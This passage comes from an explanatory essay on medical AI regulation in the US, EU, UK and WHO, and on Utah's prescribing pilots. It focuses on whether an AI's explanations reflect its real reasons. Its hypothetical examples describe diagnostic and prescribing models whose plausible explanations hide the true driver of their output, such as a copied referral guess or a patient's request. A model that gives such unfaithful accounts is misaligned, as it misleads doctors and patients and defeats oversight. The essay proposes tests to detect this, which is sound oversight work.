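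Software that fails any of the four conditions can still be sold as a device if the company meets a different standard. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e. Premarket approval*, companies generally need the FDA's approval before selling devices in class III, the highest-risk class, and must provide evidence that the devices are safe and effective. For many medium-risk devices, companies can take an easier route by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

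| | Exempt decision support | Diagnostic AI regulated as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Company describes its validation to doctors | Company usually submits performance evidence to the FDA before sale |
| Explanation | Doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation | No general duty to give reasons for each result |
| Test of faithfulness | None specified | None specified |

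American law therefore applies something like the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Congress lets a company skip the FDA's review of its evidence if doctors can check the software's advice. If they can't, because the software reads scans or they don't have time, the company has to prove that the software works. This distinction makes sense for programs that follow published guidelines, but less sense for language models, which can produce a rationale that doctors can check, whether or not it led to the advice.

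The FDA is considering how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the agency doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for these devices, and that formal guidance could still be several steps away.

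The paper compares evaluating a device to training a doctor, who takes exams, practises under supervision and is then reassessed. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the exam stage might cover. None of them is whether the device's stated reasons are its real ones. Three could still catch something wrong with response D, in which the model copied a wrong guess of pneumonia, but the one on communication probably could not:

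| Proposed element | What testers would look for | Effect on response D |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering and analysis | Missing diagnoses, or settling on one too early | Could catch the wrong diagnosis, but not the copying |
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence | Could catch it if the model sounded too sure |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers after rewording or reordering the input | Could reveal the copying if testers also removed the letter |
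| Communication and comprehension | Poor explanations, coercive language, automation bias | Unlikely to help, because the explanation is clear |

The robustness tests would need only a small addition. Testers will already be running each case several times with altered wording, so they could also run it without the referral letter and check whether the explanation accounts for any change in the answer. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA would evaluate the device as users will see it, not the underlying model alone, so the evaluation would include the explanation on the doctor's screen.

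Clinical confirmation would follow these tests. Innolitics lists five methods for it: running the device on old patient records, running it alongside normal care with its output hidden from staff, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its performance on real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not think every device would need a prospective study. The agency is also considering whether independent organisations could do some of the testing, and the American Medical Association wants a similar arrangement for explanations.

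The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One option is for independent clinicians to review samples of real inputs and outputs. A clinician who read the referral letters as well as the device's diagnoses might notice after a few dozen cases that the two nearly always agreed. But they would also agree if the family doctors were accurate, so she would still need to run some cases without the letters to see whether the device was relying on them.

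Another way to get a faithful account is to keep the language model out of the decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Because the protocol determines what happens, its steps can provide a true account of the process, as the old digitalis program's code did. However, the product can only do what someone has written into the protocol.

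### The EU's AI Act and device rules

The European Union regulates medical AI through two laws. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to show by clinical evaluation that a device is safe and performs as intended. For software, EU guidance from 2020 divides this into showing that the output is medically associated with the patient's condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that it achieves its purpose in the intended patients. A manufacturer could show all three for a model that gives no reasons for its output.

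The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if it uses AI and needs an outside body to assess it, which includes nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. A separate list, Annex III, makes some other uses high-risk as well. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining it | The hospital |
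| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it | Staff who oversee the system |
| 15 | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | The hospital |
| 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the AI Act will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws from August 2, 2028. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* notes that these products include medical devices. An EU hospital that buys a diagnostic model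 today therefore can't rely on these duties.

Some products may avoid the AI Act's duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems sold before the deadline must comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit the Act's duties where another law already has equivalent requirements for AI. The Medical Device Regulation has no specific duty to explain an AI's output, so it is no obvious substitute for Article 13.

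When Article 13 applies, it will be possible to read it in the same two ways as the American test. The maker of response B could argue that its explanation lets doctors interpret the diagnosis because it cites real findings. A hospital could reply that doctors can't interpret a diagnosis correctly if they think it came from the swollen calf and it actually came from the letter. The hospital has the better argument if it uses the model as a second opinion. Article 13 gives no way to settle this, whereas Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. According to Orrick, the Commission must also ask European standards bodies for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. Those standards would be a good place for a test of faithfulness.

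Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a diagnostic device doesn't fall under it merely because it is high-risk. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and some that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. The woman with the clot might therefore be entitled to an explanation if an AI decided she could wait three hours, but this article wouldn't entitle her to one if another AI then told her doctor that she had pneumonia.

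It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet.

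Even when Article 86 applies, it requires an explanation of the main elements of the hospital's decision, not the model's. A doctor could meet that requirement by giving her own reasons, as long as she also explained the AI's role. That might not help a patient who suspects that the AI used information it shouldn't have.

### The Court of Justice on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice considered what that information must include. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She asked the agency how it had reached that result.

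The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The agency had to explain this in a concise and intelligible form, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

This is the clearest demand for faithfulness in any of these rules. A good argument for refusing the contract would not satisfy the ruling if the agency had refused it for another reason. A perturbation test can also check the kind of explanation the Court suggested. If the agency said that a higher income would have changed the result, someone could enter the higher income and see whether it did.

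The ruling could help the patient described earlier, whose low place on a kidney transplant list was due to missed appointments. A letter saying that she would have ranked higher with no missed appointments would describe the principles the system had applied, while a letter attributing her rank to her weak heart would not.

But the right applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect. A transplant committee's decision probably falls outside the rule if the committee really considers each patient, but the position is less clear if it nearly always accepts the computer's ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it. A court might treat a transplant ranking the same way. A patient's claim would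 be weaker for an ordinary diagnosis that a doctor reviews, even though the doctor may add little because of automation bias.

The Court also held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with this access could compare the explanation with the system itself. But nobody has to do so before the system goes into use, and a patient who has received a plausible explanation may see no reason to complain.

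### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) requires medical devices to be safe and to perform as their makers intend. In 2024 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. These recommend, but do not require, telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. They define logic as information about how the device reached a result or the basis for a recommendation. A company could therefore follow the principles by giving either a faithful account of how the device reached its result or a justification for its recommendation. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

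When a significant decision is made about someone without meaningful human involvement, British data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires organisations to give them information about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Guidance from the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 recommends explaining both the reasons for a decision and the system's safety and performance, which it treats as separate subjects. A patient could therefore learn how often a system is right and why it reached its result, but the law doesn't specify how the hospital should verify the explanation of why.

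The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise governments. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health makes transparency and explainability one of six principles. It acknowledges that a fully explainable algorithm may be less accurate, but doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up. The WHO's 2023 guidance on regulation is more specific about performance. It recommends testing a system on data from outside the setting where developers built it, and matching the clinical evidence to the risk, with randomised trials as an option for the riskiest tools. Neither document gives regulators a method for checking a model's explanations.

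### Utah's prescribing pilots

Under all these rules, a professional usually stands between the AI and the patient. Utah is testing an arrangement with less professional involvement. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that tries out a product under agreed conditions. Under one such agreement, announced in January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review its first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the AI decides only whether the patient should continue taking it.

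In a second pilot, which began on October 5, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the AI's decisions after it has made them, and after that they check a sample each week.

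In this review of outputs, the physician decides whether a cream suits the patient, and can do so without knowing why the AI chose it. A patient might ask for a particular retinoid cream by name after seeing it advertised. The AI prescribes it and writes that the patient has mild acne with blocked pores and is not pregnant, which matters because doctors generally avoid retinoids in pregnancy. Every statement is true and the cream is a good choice, so the physician approves it. But if the AI chose the cream because the patient asked for it, it might also prescribe it to a pregnant patient who asks for it.

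Physicians can estimate an upper limit on the AI's rate of serious mistakes by reviewing its outputs. If they find none in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every serious mistake and that later patients resemble those reviewed. A pilot with few pregnant patients would provide little evidence about how well the AI works for them.

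The weekly samples are less sensitive. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20, and a hidden fault makes 1% of the prescriptions unsafe. Four patients a week would receive an unsafe prescription, but the sample would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. On average, physicians would need more than five weeks to find one. A larger sample, or one that favoured higher-risk patients, would find the fault sooner.

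This may be acceptable for acne creams. There are few treatments, most mistakes would do limited harm, and a patient whose skin gets worse will probably notice. On the risk scale in the FDA's discussion paper, an autonomous system ranks lower if its mistakes have milder consequences. But Utah's agreements can relax only state rules, and the FDA's guidance treats software that gives recommendations directly to patients as a device.

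The same staged review would be riskier for a drug whose harm appears slowly, because the physicians might approve 500 prescriptions before the first patient became ill. Nolla or the state could test the AI's explanations without waiting for patients to become ill. They could take 100 stored cases in which the patient had asked for a cream by name, delete the request and run the cases again. If the AI chose a different cream in 30 of them, and its original explanations had not mentioned the request, they would know that the explanations had left out something that affected the choice, and they would know it before the physicians stopped reviewing every prescription.
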